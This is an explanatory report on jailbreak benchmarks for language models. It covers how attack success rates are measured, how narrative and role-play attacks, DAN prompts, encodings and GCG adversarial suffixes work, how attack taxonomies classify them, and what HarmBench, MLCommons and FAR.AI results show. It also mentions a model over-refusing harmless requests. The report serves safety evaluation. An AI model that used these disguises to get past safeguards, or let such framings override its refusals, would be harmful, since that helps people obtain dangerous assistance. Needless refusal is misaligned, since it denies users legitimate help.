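# Narrative and Role-Play Jailbreaks in Language Model Security Benchmarks: Inclusion and Comparability

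## What a jailbreak benchmark measures

A jailbreak benchmark is a standard test of how often someone can get a language model to break its safety rules by disguising a harmful request. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers want them to help with nearly everything but refuse a short list of things, such as help with weapons or fraud. The models usually refuse plain requests for these things. The benchmark tests whether they still refuse when the same request comes in another form, such as inside a story or with a string of odd characters attached.

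Refusal comes mostly from training. Developers first train a model on a large body of text. This stage, called pretraining, gives the model its knowledge and fluency. Further training, often guided by people's ratings of sample answers, teaches it to follow instructions and decline certain kinds of request. The model generally keeps the underlying knowledge, so it can still be capable of answering requests it has learned to decline. Many developers also add filters that check the model's inputs and outputs.

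A jailbreak is an input meant to get past a model's safeguards. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) define it in *Jailbroken* through a pair of prompts. The attacker has a request that the model would refuse, and sends a modified version in the hope of getting an answer to the original. The attacker wants something the model can do but has learned to withhold, so a model that merely makes an arithmetic mistake has not been jailbroken.

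### Benchmarks and red teaming

Red teaming came before jailbreak benchmarks. In red teaming, a group of evaluators attacks a system freely, changes tactics as it learns, and reports the failures it finds. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) contrasts this with benchmarks, which mostly consist of a fixed set of test cases, and counts the red team's freedom to adapt as its main advantage. But red-teaming results are hard to repeat. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they can vary with the make-up of the team, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools. The number of failures a red team finds also doesn't show how common failures are, because the team looks where they seem likely. A benchmark lacks the freedom to adapt, but it measures a failure rate in the same way on every system.

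Published work does not always make this distinction. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes red-team testing as adversarial probing for vulnerabilities and includes automated tests of refusal under that heading. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) also uses "red teaming" for both, and observes that the practice traditionally produced qualitative findings but now increasingly produces numbers. In this report, "red teaming" means only the open-ended search.

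The strength of the evidence from a jailbreak benchmark depends on how rare failures are. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this for a system that gives no harmful answers on a benchmark of 520 requests. That result is about fourteen times as likely if the system's true rate of harmful answers is 0.5 percent than if it is 1 percent, which makes it good evidence for the lower rate. But it is only 1.3 times as likely if the rate is 0.05 percent than if it is 0.1 percent, which is close to no evidence. A reproducible failure found by a red team shows that the system can produce the harmful output under some conditions, a possibility that no run of clean results can rule out. Kaur's calculation also assumes that the 520 trials are roughly independent, so it overstates the evidence from any benchmark whose requests resemble one another.

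### One test from start to finish

Suppose a developer has forbidden a model from explaining how to make lemonade. "Explain how to make lemonade" then stands in for the harmful request, which is the plain forbidden question that a test item is built on.

The tester first sends the request as it is, and the model refuses. The tester then disguises the request by writing it into a short story about two people who run a lemonade stall, and sends the story to the target. The target is either the model alone or the model with its filters, depending on what the tester wants to know. A judge decides whether the target's response counts as a success for the attacker. The judge may be a person, a simple rule such as a search for refusal phrases, or another language model. The attack succeeds if the response gives the amounts of lemon, sugar and water. It fails if the response tells a story about the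 stall without giving the method, although a rule that looks only for refusal phrases would score that response as a success.

The tester repeats this for many forbidden requests and computes the attack success rate, or ASR:

ASR = (requests for which the judge records a success) ÷ (requests tested)

If 30 of 200 disguised requests succeed, the ASR is 15 percent. Measuring the disguise's effect also requires the success rate without it. If 10 of the same 200 requests succeed undisguised, the baseline is 5 percent and the disguise added a net ten percentage points. A paired test puts the same requests to the same target with and without the attack. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) ran one on eight systems for MLCommons, an industry and research consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08 percent on plain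 requests to 18.65 percent under attack.

A benchmark must also fix a threat model before testing starts, stating what the attacker wants and knows, and what access and resources they have. The attacker in the MLCommons benchmark sends a single text prompt and sees the reply, but can't continue the conversation or access the model's internals or the developer's standing instructions. Wei and colleagues let their attacker see the model's replies to some variations of a request before choosing the next. Chouldechova and colleagues treat an ASR as an estimate of a probability that exists only relative to a threat model, in which they include the criteria for success and the range of requests the attacker might make. Kaur argues that a harm rate is not a property of the model, because a different attack procedure, scoring rule, threat model or sampling scheme changes the number while the model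 stays the same. The statement "This model has an ASR of 15 percent" is therefore incomplete. Among other things, it omits the judge and the number of attempts, both of which can change the figure substantially.

### Narrative attacks

The lemonade story is a narrative attack, which presents the harmful request through a story, a fictional scenario or an assigned character. Such attacks grew out of prompts that ordinary users wrote and shared after ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

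Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic study of jailbreak prompts shared online in *Do Anything Now*. They collected 15,140 prompts, dating from December 2022 to December 2023, from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and two open datasets. Of these prompts, 1,405 were jailbreaks. Of the 803 user accounts that had shared a jailbreak, 632 did so only once, while 28 kept refining and reposting theirs for more than 100 days.

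The researchers grouped the jailbreaks by similarity of wording. The earliest and most widespread of the large groups consisted of variants of "DAN" ("do anything now"), which assign ChatGPT a character supposedly not bound by the rules. Another group builds a fictional world around the request. A third, which the researchers named "Narrative", demands answers in a narrative style. It appeared only after May 2023, and on a single website. Some shared jailbreaks were not stories, and many mixed several techniques. But most were close in meaning to harmless prompts that ask ChatGPT to play a character in a game, so they are hard to filter out without also blocking the harmless ones.

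The study then tested how well the prompts worked on 390 questions that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited. On GPT-3.5, the model behind the free ChatGPT of the time, the average ASR was 41 percent with no jailbreak, 68.5 percent across the jailbreaks tested and 99.8 percent for the best one. The rate without a jailbreak was high because the question set included requests for legal opinions and political campaign material, which the model often answered when asked directly. A reader who saw only the 68.5 percent figure would therefore considerably overestimate the jailbreaks' effect.

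These results are for models from 2023, and even that year the prompts quickly became less effective. Against the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released in November 2023, about 71 percent of them had an ASR below 10 percent, though rewording the strongest ones restored much of their effectiveness. In *Anyone Can Jailbreak*, Mustafa, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that prompts that presented the request as an expert's professional query no longer worked on the newest models they tried, while some fictional framings still did. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) from the research organisation FAR.AI, which covers weapons and offensive hacking, reports that some systems resist the kinds of jailbreak tested and others have numerous vulnerabilities.

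Mustafa and colleagues say a narrative attack requires only plain language and ordinary access to a chatbot, with no technical skill. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, describe the same hand-made jailbreaks as the product of considerable human ingenuity. Both can be right, since a good jailbreak may take talent to invent but none to copy. The 632 accounts that shared a jailbreak only once fit that reading.

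### Adversarial suffixes and AdvBench

Zou and colleagues wanted an attack that didn't depend on human ingenuity. Their method leaves the harmful request unchanged and adds an adversarial suffix, a string of characters that often means nothing to a human reader. A program finds the string by trial, changing the suffix a piece at a time and keeping the changes that make the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing to the request. The researchers called the method Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), and it became the best-known example of its kind.

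The search needs far more access than a story does. It uses the model's weights, the internal numbers set by training, to work out which changes look promising, so it runs only on models whose weights the attacker holds. It also takes programming skill and computing power. The paper was alarming in 2023 because the suffixes transferred from the small, freely downloadable models on which they were found to commercial chatbots whose weights were private. Across 388 requests, the ASR was 86.6 percent on GPT-3.5, 46.9 percent on GPT-4 and 2.1 percent on Claude 2, where a request counted as a success if any of several suffixes worked. With the plain request alone, the figures were 1.8, 8.0 and 0 percent. Transfer also narrows the gap in skill between the two kinds of attack, because somebody who receives a working suffix can paste it as easily as a story.

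The researchers built AdvBench to measure this. One part holds 500 harmful strings that the attacker tries to make the model reproduce exactly. The other holds 500 harmful behaviours written as instructions, and any reasonable attempt to comply counts as a success. The second part has stayed in use longer, in a version with 520 instructions. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that AdvBench was the dataset researchers reused most. Its instructions come without any disguise, so a tester can wrap one in a story just as well as attach a suffix to it, even though the dataset was created for work on suffixes.

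### Why jailbreaks work

Most later work leans on two explanations that Wei and colleagues proposed in 2023.

They called the first "competing objectives". Training rewards a model for continuing text plausibly, following instructions and being safe, and a prompt can set these goals against one another. The DAN role-play prompts are a good example. They give detailed instructions on how to play the character, and a refusal would break those instructions, so the model's training to follow instructions conflicts with its training to refuse.

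The second is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers a far wider range of text than safety training does, so a model may understand forms of input in which it never learned to refuse. The researchers' clearest example was a request written in a computer encoding that turns text into a jumble of letters and digits. GPT-4 was vulnerable because it could read the encoding, and it sometimes answered encoded requests that it refused in plain English. The attack almost never worked on the weaker GPT-3.5, which mostly failed to understand the input.

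Suffixes draw on both explanations. The search looks for a suffix that makes the model begin its reply by agreeing, an idea that Zou and colleagues credit partly to Wei's group. The model's objectives then compete, because continuing an agreeable reply is more plausible as text than abruptly reversing it. But the suffix also looks like nothing a developer would think to include in safety training, and this seems the more natural explanation for why so strange an input gets through. Narrative attacks don't belong wholly to the first explanation, competing objectives, either. In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) rewrote harmful requests as allegories, theological disputes and other literary forms. Across 31 models, the ASR rose from 3.84 percent on the original requests to about 55 percent on the rewritten ones. They attribute this effect both to the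 absorbing analytical task the target has to complete and to the unfamiliar language.

Neither explanation is an established mechanism. Wei and colleagues could not inspect how OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their models, and they described their confirmation as indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the two explanations a prominent hypothesis and described the causes as insufficiently understood. As a rough guide, competing objectives best explain attacks that assign the model a character, and mismatched generalization best explains attacks that use strange-looking input, though the two overlap a good deal. Sorting attacks into families requires firmer rules than this.

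In the same 2023 experiments, the strongest role-play prompt succeeded against GPT-4 on 75 percent of a set of 32 harmful requests. Every role-play prompt failed on every request against Anthropic's Claude v1.3, which also over-refused by rejecting a harmless question placed inside one of these prompts. Yet combinations of other techniques succeeded against Claude v1.3 on as many as 84 percent of the requests. A benchmark made only of role-play prompts would therefore have given Claude v1.3 a perfect score, but leaving them out would not have shown the clearest difference between the two models.

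Whether narrative attacks belong in a standard benchmark depends on what the score is supposed to cover. A separate question is when two success rates can be compared. In 2026, Maple and colleagues reported a rate of 18.65 percent, and Galisai and colleagues reported 55 percent. Both projects build on AILuminate, MLCommons' general safety benchmark, but they used different models, disguises, and judges. Readers can't tell from the two percentages alone which of these differences explains the gap.

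## Classifying attacks so that each prompt has one place

A benchmark's overall ASR is an average over its attacks, so it depends on the share of each kind. In version 1.0 of the MLCommons benchmark, Maple and colleagues found that role-play and template attacks produced unsafe responses 35.7 percent of the time, averaged across systems. Encodings, direct commands to ignore the rules and small changes of wording did so 12.0 to 14.9 percent of the time. With rates of about 36 and 13 percent, a test set that is half role-play would give an ASR of about 24.5 percent, and one that is a tenth role-play would give about 15 percent on the same models. Someone who saw only the two totals might conclude that the models had become safer.

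Real test sets can be very lopsided. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that unfold over several messages, has 3,707 items that rely on a role or a scene and 34 that rely on obfuscation or encoding. Failing all 34 instead of none would raise a model's total ASR by less than one percentage point.

As a remedy, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) propose in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* to settle the classification before collecting any prompts. They argue that every jailbreak evaluation already follows some rules about which attacks count, how many of each to include and how to combine the results, even if nobody has written them down. When the rules stay unwritten, well-known role-play templates tend to crowd out less visible techniques, and nobody can tell what the benchmark covered. MLCommons had this problem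 with version 0.5 of its benchmark, which grouped attacks under loose descriptive labels, and users had trouble working out which kinds of manipulation a model resisted. The new paper is version 0.7, which MLCommons presented as groundwork rather than a benchmark release.

### Hazards and attacks

Version 0.7 separates hazards from attacks, which people often confuse. A hazard is a kind of harm that a response could cause, such as a violation of privacy or help with a violent crime. An attack is the method used in a prompt to obtain that response. The two are independent, since a request about any hazard can be put in a story, an encoding or some other form.

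Many security frameworks classify only by harm. That suits a risk register, but a high failure rate under "privacy" doesn't show whether stories or encodings caused the failures, so a tester can't tell which defence needs work. Classifying by attack as well lets the tester put the results in a grid of hazards and attacks. Version 1.0 has eleven hazards and eight attack categories. It publishes totals for every hazard and for seven of the attack categories, but not the results for each combination of hazard and attack, so a reader can't check whether role-play works better for some hazards than for others.

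### The six requirements

Maple and colleagues set six requirements for a classification of attacks that a benchmark can use:

1. It covers only single prompts sent to a finished model. If a benchmark also included tampered training data or flaws in the surrounding software, nobody could tell whether the prompt or the system had caused a failure.
2. Its top-level categories describe how prompts work, and not what harm results.
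3. Each prompt belongs to exactly one leaf, a category at the end of a branch that has no further subdivisions. A prompt that appeared under two leaves would inflate the apparent coverage.
4. Each branching point uses a single criterion. If some subdivisions go by intent and others by format, a new attack may fit two of them.
5. Each category contains prompts that a tester can actually run. "Indirect reasoning abuse" is the paper's example of a label too abstract to test.
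6. The categories together span the main families of attack, so that the benchmark doesn't end up testing role-play and little else.

The paper scores eight earlier taxonomies against this list of six requirements. Sorokoletova and colleagues' taxonomy meets three. The taxonomies by Rababah and colleagues, by Hong and colleagues, and by the organisers of the HackAPrompt hacking competition meet two each, and the other four meet one each. MLCommons' own taxonomy meets all six.

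This result reflects less badly on the earlier work than it seems to, because MLCommons wrote the requirements for its own purpose, whereas most of the others were surveying a literature or sorting competition entries. The paper acknowledges that these different purposes led to different structures. A designer can also meet the third requirement by excluding awkward cases, and MLCommons does some of this. Version 0.7 excludes prompts that combine several techniques with none clearly dominant, and leaves them for a later extension.

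### Branches, leaves and tiers

The researchers built the taxonomy by searching publications from 2015 to 2025 and collections kept by practitioners. They classified reusable kinds of attack rather than individual prompts. They drafted a tree from existing knowledge, tried to place every collected attack in it, and revised it until each attack had one leaf and no leaf served as a catch-all. The final tree has four branches, eight categories and seventeen leaves.

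| Branch | What the attacker does | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Changes the surface of the request while keeping its meaning | Edits made by hand for one prompt; edits made for reuse across many prompts |
| Encoding abuse | Changes how the text is represented or packaged | Encodings and special-character tricks; wrappers such as structured data formats |
| Overt carriers | Openly tells the model to behave under different rules | Direct overrides; role-play and templates |
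| Composition and ordering | Arranges the parts of the prompt so that the harmful part gets through | Content framing and deception; assembly from fragments |

No benchmark can run every variant of every attack, so version 0.7 also sorts the mechanisms into three tiers. The benchmark reports results on Tier 1, which was chosen for breadth across the branches, support in the literature and quality of implementation. Tiers 2 and 3 are for wider research and later expansion.

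Version 1.0 kept the taxonomy unchanged and implemented twelve attacks, which cover all eight categories but not all seventeen leaves. At least four categories therefore have only one attack each. The score for such a category is the score of that one attack, and another attack from the same category might have done much better or worse.

### Where stories and suffixes go

The paper classifies role-play as an overt carrier, along with the fixed templates that people copy and paste. Most fictional scenarios fall under composition and ordering, where the paper lists "scenario-based scaffolding" and harmless context placed before a harmful request. A prompt that gives the model a character free of all rules is therefore on a different branch from the short story about the lemonade stall.

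MLCommons thus has no single category for narrative attacks as this report defines them. The 35.7 percent figure covers role-play and templates, so it can include templates that tell no story and omit stories that assign no character. Maple and colleagues describe it as a result for "narrative" and template-based attacks, which is broader than the category's place in the tree suggests. They published no score for content framing and deception because their automated judge could not assess that attack properly. Because MLCommons keeps its choice of attacks secret to stop developers from training against them, readers can't tell how much fiction the published scores cover.

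The paper classifies adversarial suffixes under perturbation. It calls them "adversarial triggers" and groups them with edits made for reuse, because one string can work on many requests. They fit this category only loosely, since a suffix adds text to the request without changing the original wording. Automated search also appears under composition and ordering, as a way to improve a prompt's structure. But search is how an attacker finds a prompt, and the finished text may show no trace of it. Two nearly identical stories could therefore end up on different leaves of the taxonomy because a person wrote one and a program found the other.

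*Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), a project that turns published attacks into runnable code, avoids this problem by giving every attack two labels. "Search" describes how the attack produces its prompts, from writing one in a single pass to repeatedly testing prompts against the target. "Carrier" describes how the prompt packages the harmful request. Role-play and stories share one carrier, the contextual wrapper, whoever or whatever wrote them. This arrangement is more useful for a benchmark that studies narrative attacks, because the carrier label alone identifies all of them.

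### Pretending and persuading

Version 0.7 excludes attacks that take more than one message because they depend on the state of the conversation and on an attacker who adapts, both of which make a controlled test difficult. This boundary is easy to apply to narrative attacks, since a story is in scope only if it is told in a single message.

The paper excludes attacks that rely mainly on social engineering, by which it means deceiving people, as in phishing, where success depends on what a person does afterwards. Many narrative attacks also use persuasion, such as a character who begs for help or claims to be a doctor with a dying patient. These attacks stay in scope because they try to persuade the model, not a person.

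Classification within the taxonomy is then difficult because none of the eight categories covers persuasion aimed at the model. An annotator has to label the prompt with the begging character as either role-play or content framing, and neither label records the begging. If that prompt succeeds more often than a plainer story, the difference will count towards the category's score as an effect of the fiction, although the begging may have caused it.

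Damianakis and Psounis (2026) do separate the two in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey common in security research). Their taxonomy, PIAtlas, covers prompt injection, in which an attacker's text overrides the instructions that an application or its user has given the model. Of its six classes, "social engineering" means giving the model a reason to comply, and "scenario framing" means changing the situation in which it judges the request. In common unclear cases, a real-world purpose counts as social engineering and a fictional world as scenario framing. Giving the model a character is also scenario framing, but a person who claims a role for themselves is using social engineering.

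The researchers concede that merging the two classes would make sense, though it would lose the difference between a reason and a situation. The two classes were also one of the more common pairs in the attacks they labelled. An annotator can therefore identify persuasion and pretence separately within a prompt, but often could not sort whole prompts into persuasive or fictional ones, because a prompt may use both.

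### Other ways to divide the field

Not every scheme that classifies attacks by their dominant mechanism has a separate category for role-play. In another survey titled *SoK*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) introduce an evaluation framework called Security Cube and sort attacks into seven types. Some types are based on how the attacker produces the prompt, for example with another language model or with the target's internal signals, as in the GCG suffix attack. Others are based on what the prompt does. The "strategy" type covers human-designed devices in general, including the DAN role-play prompts and an attack that works by persuasion. The "flaw" type covers attacks on specific weaknesses, such as gaps in the training data, and includes encodings. These types are useful for comparing the access and computing power that attacks need, but readers could not get a separate score for role-play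 from them.

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* takes prompts apart instead of filing them whole. It has a list of 67 techniques, which it calls primitives:

- 23 core strategies, which carry the harmful request and can work alone;
- 21 augmentations, which strengthen an attack without carrying the request, such as assigning the model a persona;
- 17 transforms, which change the form of the content, for instance by encoding it;
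- 6 follow-ups, fixed messages sent after the model's first reply.

In FAR.AI's list, a test prompt has one core strategy, any number of augmentations, at most one transform and possibly a follow-up. Mixed attacks are the norm, and there are more than a hundred million valid combinations. The list leaves out methods that search against a live target, including GCG, because running them across so many combinations would take too many resources. FAR.AI's list and the MLCommons taxonomy therefore differ in what they cover as well as in how they count.

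How much this matters depends on how common mixed attacks are. Damianakis and Psounis labeled 4,663 attack templates from thirteen benchmarks with every class and technique each one used. Only 38.3 percent belonged to a single class, and the median template had two classes and three techniques. These templates are prompt injections, and the sample excluded dedicated jailbreak benchmarks, so the share could differ among narrative jailbreaks. Mixing is probably not rare there either, since many of the jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues collected online combined several techniques.

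The main argument for the one-leaf rule, made by Maple and colleagues, is that overlapping categories make annotators disagree and so make scores unstable. But when Damianakis and Psounis had a language model assign multiple labels, it agreed closely with a human annotator on a sample of 300 templates, scoring 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for techniques, where 1 is perfect agreement. The human was the paper's first author, who knows the scheme better than anyone, so outside annotators might well do worse. Even so, the result suggests that consistent labelling depends more on clear rules than on using a single label. A stronger argument for the one-leaf rule is that the category counts add up to the total when each prompt has one label.

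### One mixed prompt in five schemes

Suppose a prompt asks the model to play a retired stallholder, sets a scene in which he teaches an apprentice, and encodes the request for the lemonade method. The table shows where each scheme would put this prompt. The fifth scheme is *JailBound* (2026), an evaluation framework with a separate category for hybrid attacks.

| Scheme | Where the prompt goes | Does it count as role-play? |
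|---|---|---|
| Maple and colleagues, version 0.7 | Overt carriers, composition and ordering, or encoding abuse, whichever dominates; outside the taxonomy if none does | Only if the character dominates |
| Xu and colleagues | Strategy if the character or story dominates, flaw if the encoding does | There is no such category |
| *JailBound* | Compositional or hybrid attacks | No |
| Damianakis and Psounis | Scenario framing (persona and fiction) and obfuscation (encoding) | Yes, and also as fiction and encoding |
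| *AI Security Leaderboard* | A core strategy (the story) with an augmentation (the character) and a transform (the encoding) | Yes, as one ingredient of three |

Suppose a benchmark has 100 prompts, of which 20 use only a character, 20 use only an encoding, and 60 combine the two like the prompt above. Labeling each ingredient gives 80 role-play prompts. If the mixed prompts go in a hybrid category, 20 role-play prompts remain. Under version 0.7, the count is 80 if annotators judge that the character dominates in the mixed prompts and 20 if they judge that the encoding does. If they judge that neither dominates, the mixed prompts are excluded and role-play makes up half of the remaining 40.

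The success rate also depends on how the mixed prompts are classified. Suppose 6 of the 20 character-only prompts succeed, and 36 of the 60 mixed ones. The ASR for role-play is then 30 percent if the mixed prompts are filed elsewhere and 52.5 percent if they count as role-play, even though the model's responses are the same.

With a hybrid category, each prompt still has one leaf and annotators avoid a hard choice, but developers learn little about what went wrong. They learn more if annotators choose a dominant mechanism, provided that the choice is right. However, version 0.7 requires annotators to place a prompt using only what they can see in it, and which part gets a request past the safeguards depends partly on the model. In the 2023 experiments by Wei and colleagues, GPT-4 could read encoded requests and GPT-3.5 mostly could not. The encoding in the stallholder prompt might therefore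 make the attack work against GPT-4 but fail against GPT-3.5.

FAR.AI's method gets closer to measuring this. Its researchers assembled 1,000 prompts from randomly chosen techniques and, for each technique, calculated the difference in success rate between prompts with it and prompts without it. Some techniques raised the success rate on both of the models that proved vulnerable and for every type of harm, while others helped only in some cases. Each figure is an average over the prompts' other contents, so it doesn't show what happened in any single prompt. The method also needs far more test runs than having an annotator apply a rulebook.

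A one-leaf label is therefore best treated as a filing convention. It prevents double counting in the totals and helps a benchmark keep its mix of attacks steady between releases, but it can't show that role-play caused a success. A benchmark could file each prompt under one leaf for the totals and also record every ingredient the prompt contains, so that readers could compute both the 30 percent and the 52.5 percent from the same records and see why they differ.

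## What current benchmarks include and report

A benchmark's designers choose the harmful requests, attacks, target and judge, and decide what number to publish. Two 2024 frameworks, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, set the pattern by fixing most of these choices and releasing the materials, so different groups could run the same test. Shared tests were rare at the time. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed et al., 2024) cites a survey that counted 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which evaluations of leading models had used only 12 by March 2024.

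### HarmBench and JailbreakBench

HarmBench contains 510 harmful requests and compares 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences. The methods include GCG and several related suffix searches, systems in which one language model writes attacks on another, and a fixed set of hand-written jailbreaks similar to the DAN prompts. A language model trained for the purpose judges most responses. The paper reports ASR separately for each method and target, so readers can compare hand-written role-play with suffix attacks directly. No attack worked well on every target, and no defence was effective against every attack. Kaiyom and colleagues later included HarmBench as one of the five benchmarks in HELM Safety, a Stanford project that tested 24 models.

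JailbreakBench is smaller, with 100 harmful requests, some new and some from earlier datasets such as AdvBench, and 100 harmless ones on matching topics to check for over-refusal. Its first collection of attacks included GCG suffixes, prompts refined by a language model over several rounds, and a hand-written role-play template popular online. JailbreakBench also published the finished prompts. Many earlier papers had withheld theirs or relied on closed code or commercial models that kept changing, so others could not reproduce their results. A public leaderboard lists the ASR for each combination of attack and target.

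Once prompts are published, developers can train their models to refuse those exact prompts. The benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 mostly keep at least some of their materials private. They also test newer models, and most report something other than a plain attack success rate.

### MLCommons version 0.5

*AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, October 2025) presents version 0.5 of the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark. In this paired test, each system answers 1,200 AILuminate requests unaltered, then again under each of the attacks. The requests cover twelve hazards and are written in the voices of two kinds of user, one naive and one with technical knowledge.

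Goel and colleagues divide jailbreaks into templates, encodings and optimisation-based attacks. Version 0.5 uses only the first two, so it excludes GCG and other suffix searches. It includes narrative attacks, since templates include fictional scenarios, and MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* lists role-play among the techniques. But the published results identify the attacks only by number, so readers can't tell which ones use a narrative.

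The main result is the "resilience gap":

Resilience gap = share of safe responses to plain requests − share of safe responses under attack

Across 39 text models, the average share of safe responses fell from 79.89 percent on plain requests to 60.07 percent under attack, a drop of 19.81 percentage points before rounding. The drop was largest for hate, at 25.71 points, and smallest for sexual content, at 6.41 points, where the models had done worst on the plain requests. These are net figures, because attacks sometimes made a model refuse a request it had answered when asked plainly, and each such case offsets a successful jailbreak.

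The gap also depends on the plain score. The 1,200 requests come from a public practice set, so a developer could have trained a model to refuse them. That training would raise the plain score but might not help under attack, in which case the model would show a wider gap than one whose developer had never seen the set.

MLCommons converts the scores into grades by comparing each system with a reference model:

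| Grade | Rate of unsafe responses |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1 percent |
| Very Good | Up to half the reference model's rate |
| Good | Between half and one and a half times the reference rate |
| Fair | From one and a half to three times the reference rate |
| Poor | Three times the reference rate or more |

MLCommons' results page, *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, puts the boundary between Good and Fair at 23.1 percent unsafe responses and the one between Fair and Poor at 46.3 percent. These boundaries imply a rate of about 15.4 percent for the reference model. A system can therefore answer more than a fifth of the requests unsafely and still get a Good. Under attack, 35 of the 39 systems received a lower grade than on plain requests, with 29 dropping one grade and six dropping two. The other four kept their grade but also had lower scores.

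Grades don't reliably reflect the size of a change. A system that went from 24 to 45 percent unsafe would stay at Fair, while one that went from 22 to 24 percent would lose a grade. The average gap of about 20 points is therefore a better summary than the count of 35.

The judge is the weakest part of version 0.5. It is a single language model with written instructions, and it is given both the original request and the response. Goel and colleagues tested it on 921 items with known labels, which they had put through all the attack techniques. It passed 17.1 percent of the unsafe responses as safe and flagged 29.7 percent of the safe ones as unsafe. They chose it over four other candidates, one of which flagged almost no safe responses but missed 84.8 percent of the unsafe ones. They say its accuracy would not be acceptable in version 1.0.

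If the judge made errors at these rates throughout the attack phase, it would flag 40 percent of responses as unsafe when the true figure was about 19 percent. The same rates can't hold for the plain requests, because the judge flagged only about 20 percent of those responses, fewer than it would have flagged by mistake if all of them had been safe. The judge may therefore wrongly flag safe responses more often after an attack, in which case part of the 19.81-point gap comes from the judge's errors rather than the jailbreaks. The 921 items may also have been unusually hard to judge, and the real error rates may have been lower in both phases.

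The result also depends on the mix of attacks, because the total weights them all equally even though their effects differ. The two most effective attacks changed the average score a lot, while the least effective barely changed it. Under almost every attack, at least one model responded more safely than it did to plain requests.

Version 0.5 was a trial of the method, and MLCommons did not intend it as a guide to choosing a model. The researchers worked from a list of popular models, tested only open-weight ones, which anyone can download, and skipped any that failed to run. They published the results without naming the models. MLCommons planned version 1.0 for the first quarter of 2026 and has since released it. Maple and colleagues' published results for that version correspond to a gap of 7.57 points. The systems and the attacks both changed between versions, so the smaller gap does not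 show that models improved.

### The FAR.AI leaderboard

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* reports results for named models and covers only the most dangerous kinds of misuse. It uses 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and offensive hacking.

Half of the requests are plainly malicious. The other half are technical requests that state no purpose but ask for information with little or no legitimate use. The researchers wanted these because a request that is harmful only for its stated purpose becomes an ordinary question once somebody removes the purpose. A narrative attack can easily replace a malicious purpose with an innocent one, but this doesn't make the answer safe if the information itself is harmful. Outside specialists reviewed the technical requests, though they agreed less often about those on chemistry and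 explosives, where harmful and legitimate uses are closer together.

The attacks combine techniques from FAR.AI's list of 67, which includes narrative and role-play framings. The researchers took most of the techniques from papers, code repositories and online communities, then rewrote them because developers tend to block the exact wording of well-known prompts. An experienced red-teamer added another 500 combinations to the 1,000 random ones. All of them are static, meaning their text doesn't change in response to what the target does, so the test includes no suffix searches. The researchers withheld details of the successful attacks from the public version of the report, which gives no separate score for narrative attacks.

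Running 1,500 combinations against 360 requests on four models would have been too expensive, so FAR.AI filtered them in three stages. It first tested each combination on eight requests per domain and kept it for a domain only if it succeeded on at least four. It then tested the remaining combinations on 24 new requests and kept those that succeeded on at least half. Finally, it tested what was left on all 72 requests in the domain. FAR.AI calls a combination a "universal jailbreak" if it succeeded on at least 75 percent of these 72 requests.

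This demanding standard measures something different from an ASR. A combination that succeeds on 70 percent of the requests in every domain does not count, so a model with no universal jailbreaks may still have answered some harmful requests. FAR.AI uses the standard because it considers a reusable attack more useful to an attacker than an occasional success.

FAR.AI tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in the week of 29 June 2026 and the other three models in the week of 13 July:

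| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The dollar figures estimate what an attacker with FAR.AI's tools would spend, on average, to find one universal jailbreak by trying random combinations. An attacker without those tools would face other costs. For the two models on which no attempt succeeded, the figure is a statistical lower bound. Even after 1,000 failures, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.4 percent at the 95 percent confidence level, so a universal jailbreak could exist among the untried combinations. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), cautions that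 the figures measure how hard an attack is to find and are not a market price.

The announcement also says the $58 attack on Grok 4.5 worked in every domain, but the technical report does not support this. The report counts a jailbreak as universal if it passes in at least one domain, and the jailbreaks that random search found tended to work in only one.

Combinations of techniques chosen by an expert were far more likely to be universal jailbreaks than random combinations. On Grok 4.5, 77 percent of the expert combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3 percent of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46 percent and 1.8 percent. Success rates by model and domain followed almost the same order in both sets, and the expert did not uncover new kinds of weakness. This suggests that random search is a reasonable way to rank these models, though it greatly understates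 what a skilled attacker could do.

GPT-5.4-mini decides whether an attack succeeded by giving the response three ratings. The response must comply with the request, stay relevant to it, and contain at least half of the harmful content listed in a rubric for that request. On 600 responses that people had also labelled, this procedure wrongly counted 2.3 percent of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6 percent of the successful ones. It therefore tends to miss successes, the opposite of the MLCommons judge's tendency, so the success counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. The procedure doesn't check whether the harmful information is accurate.

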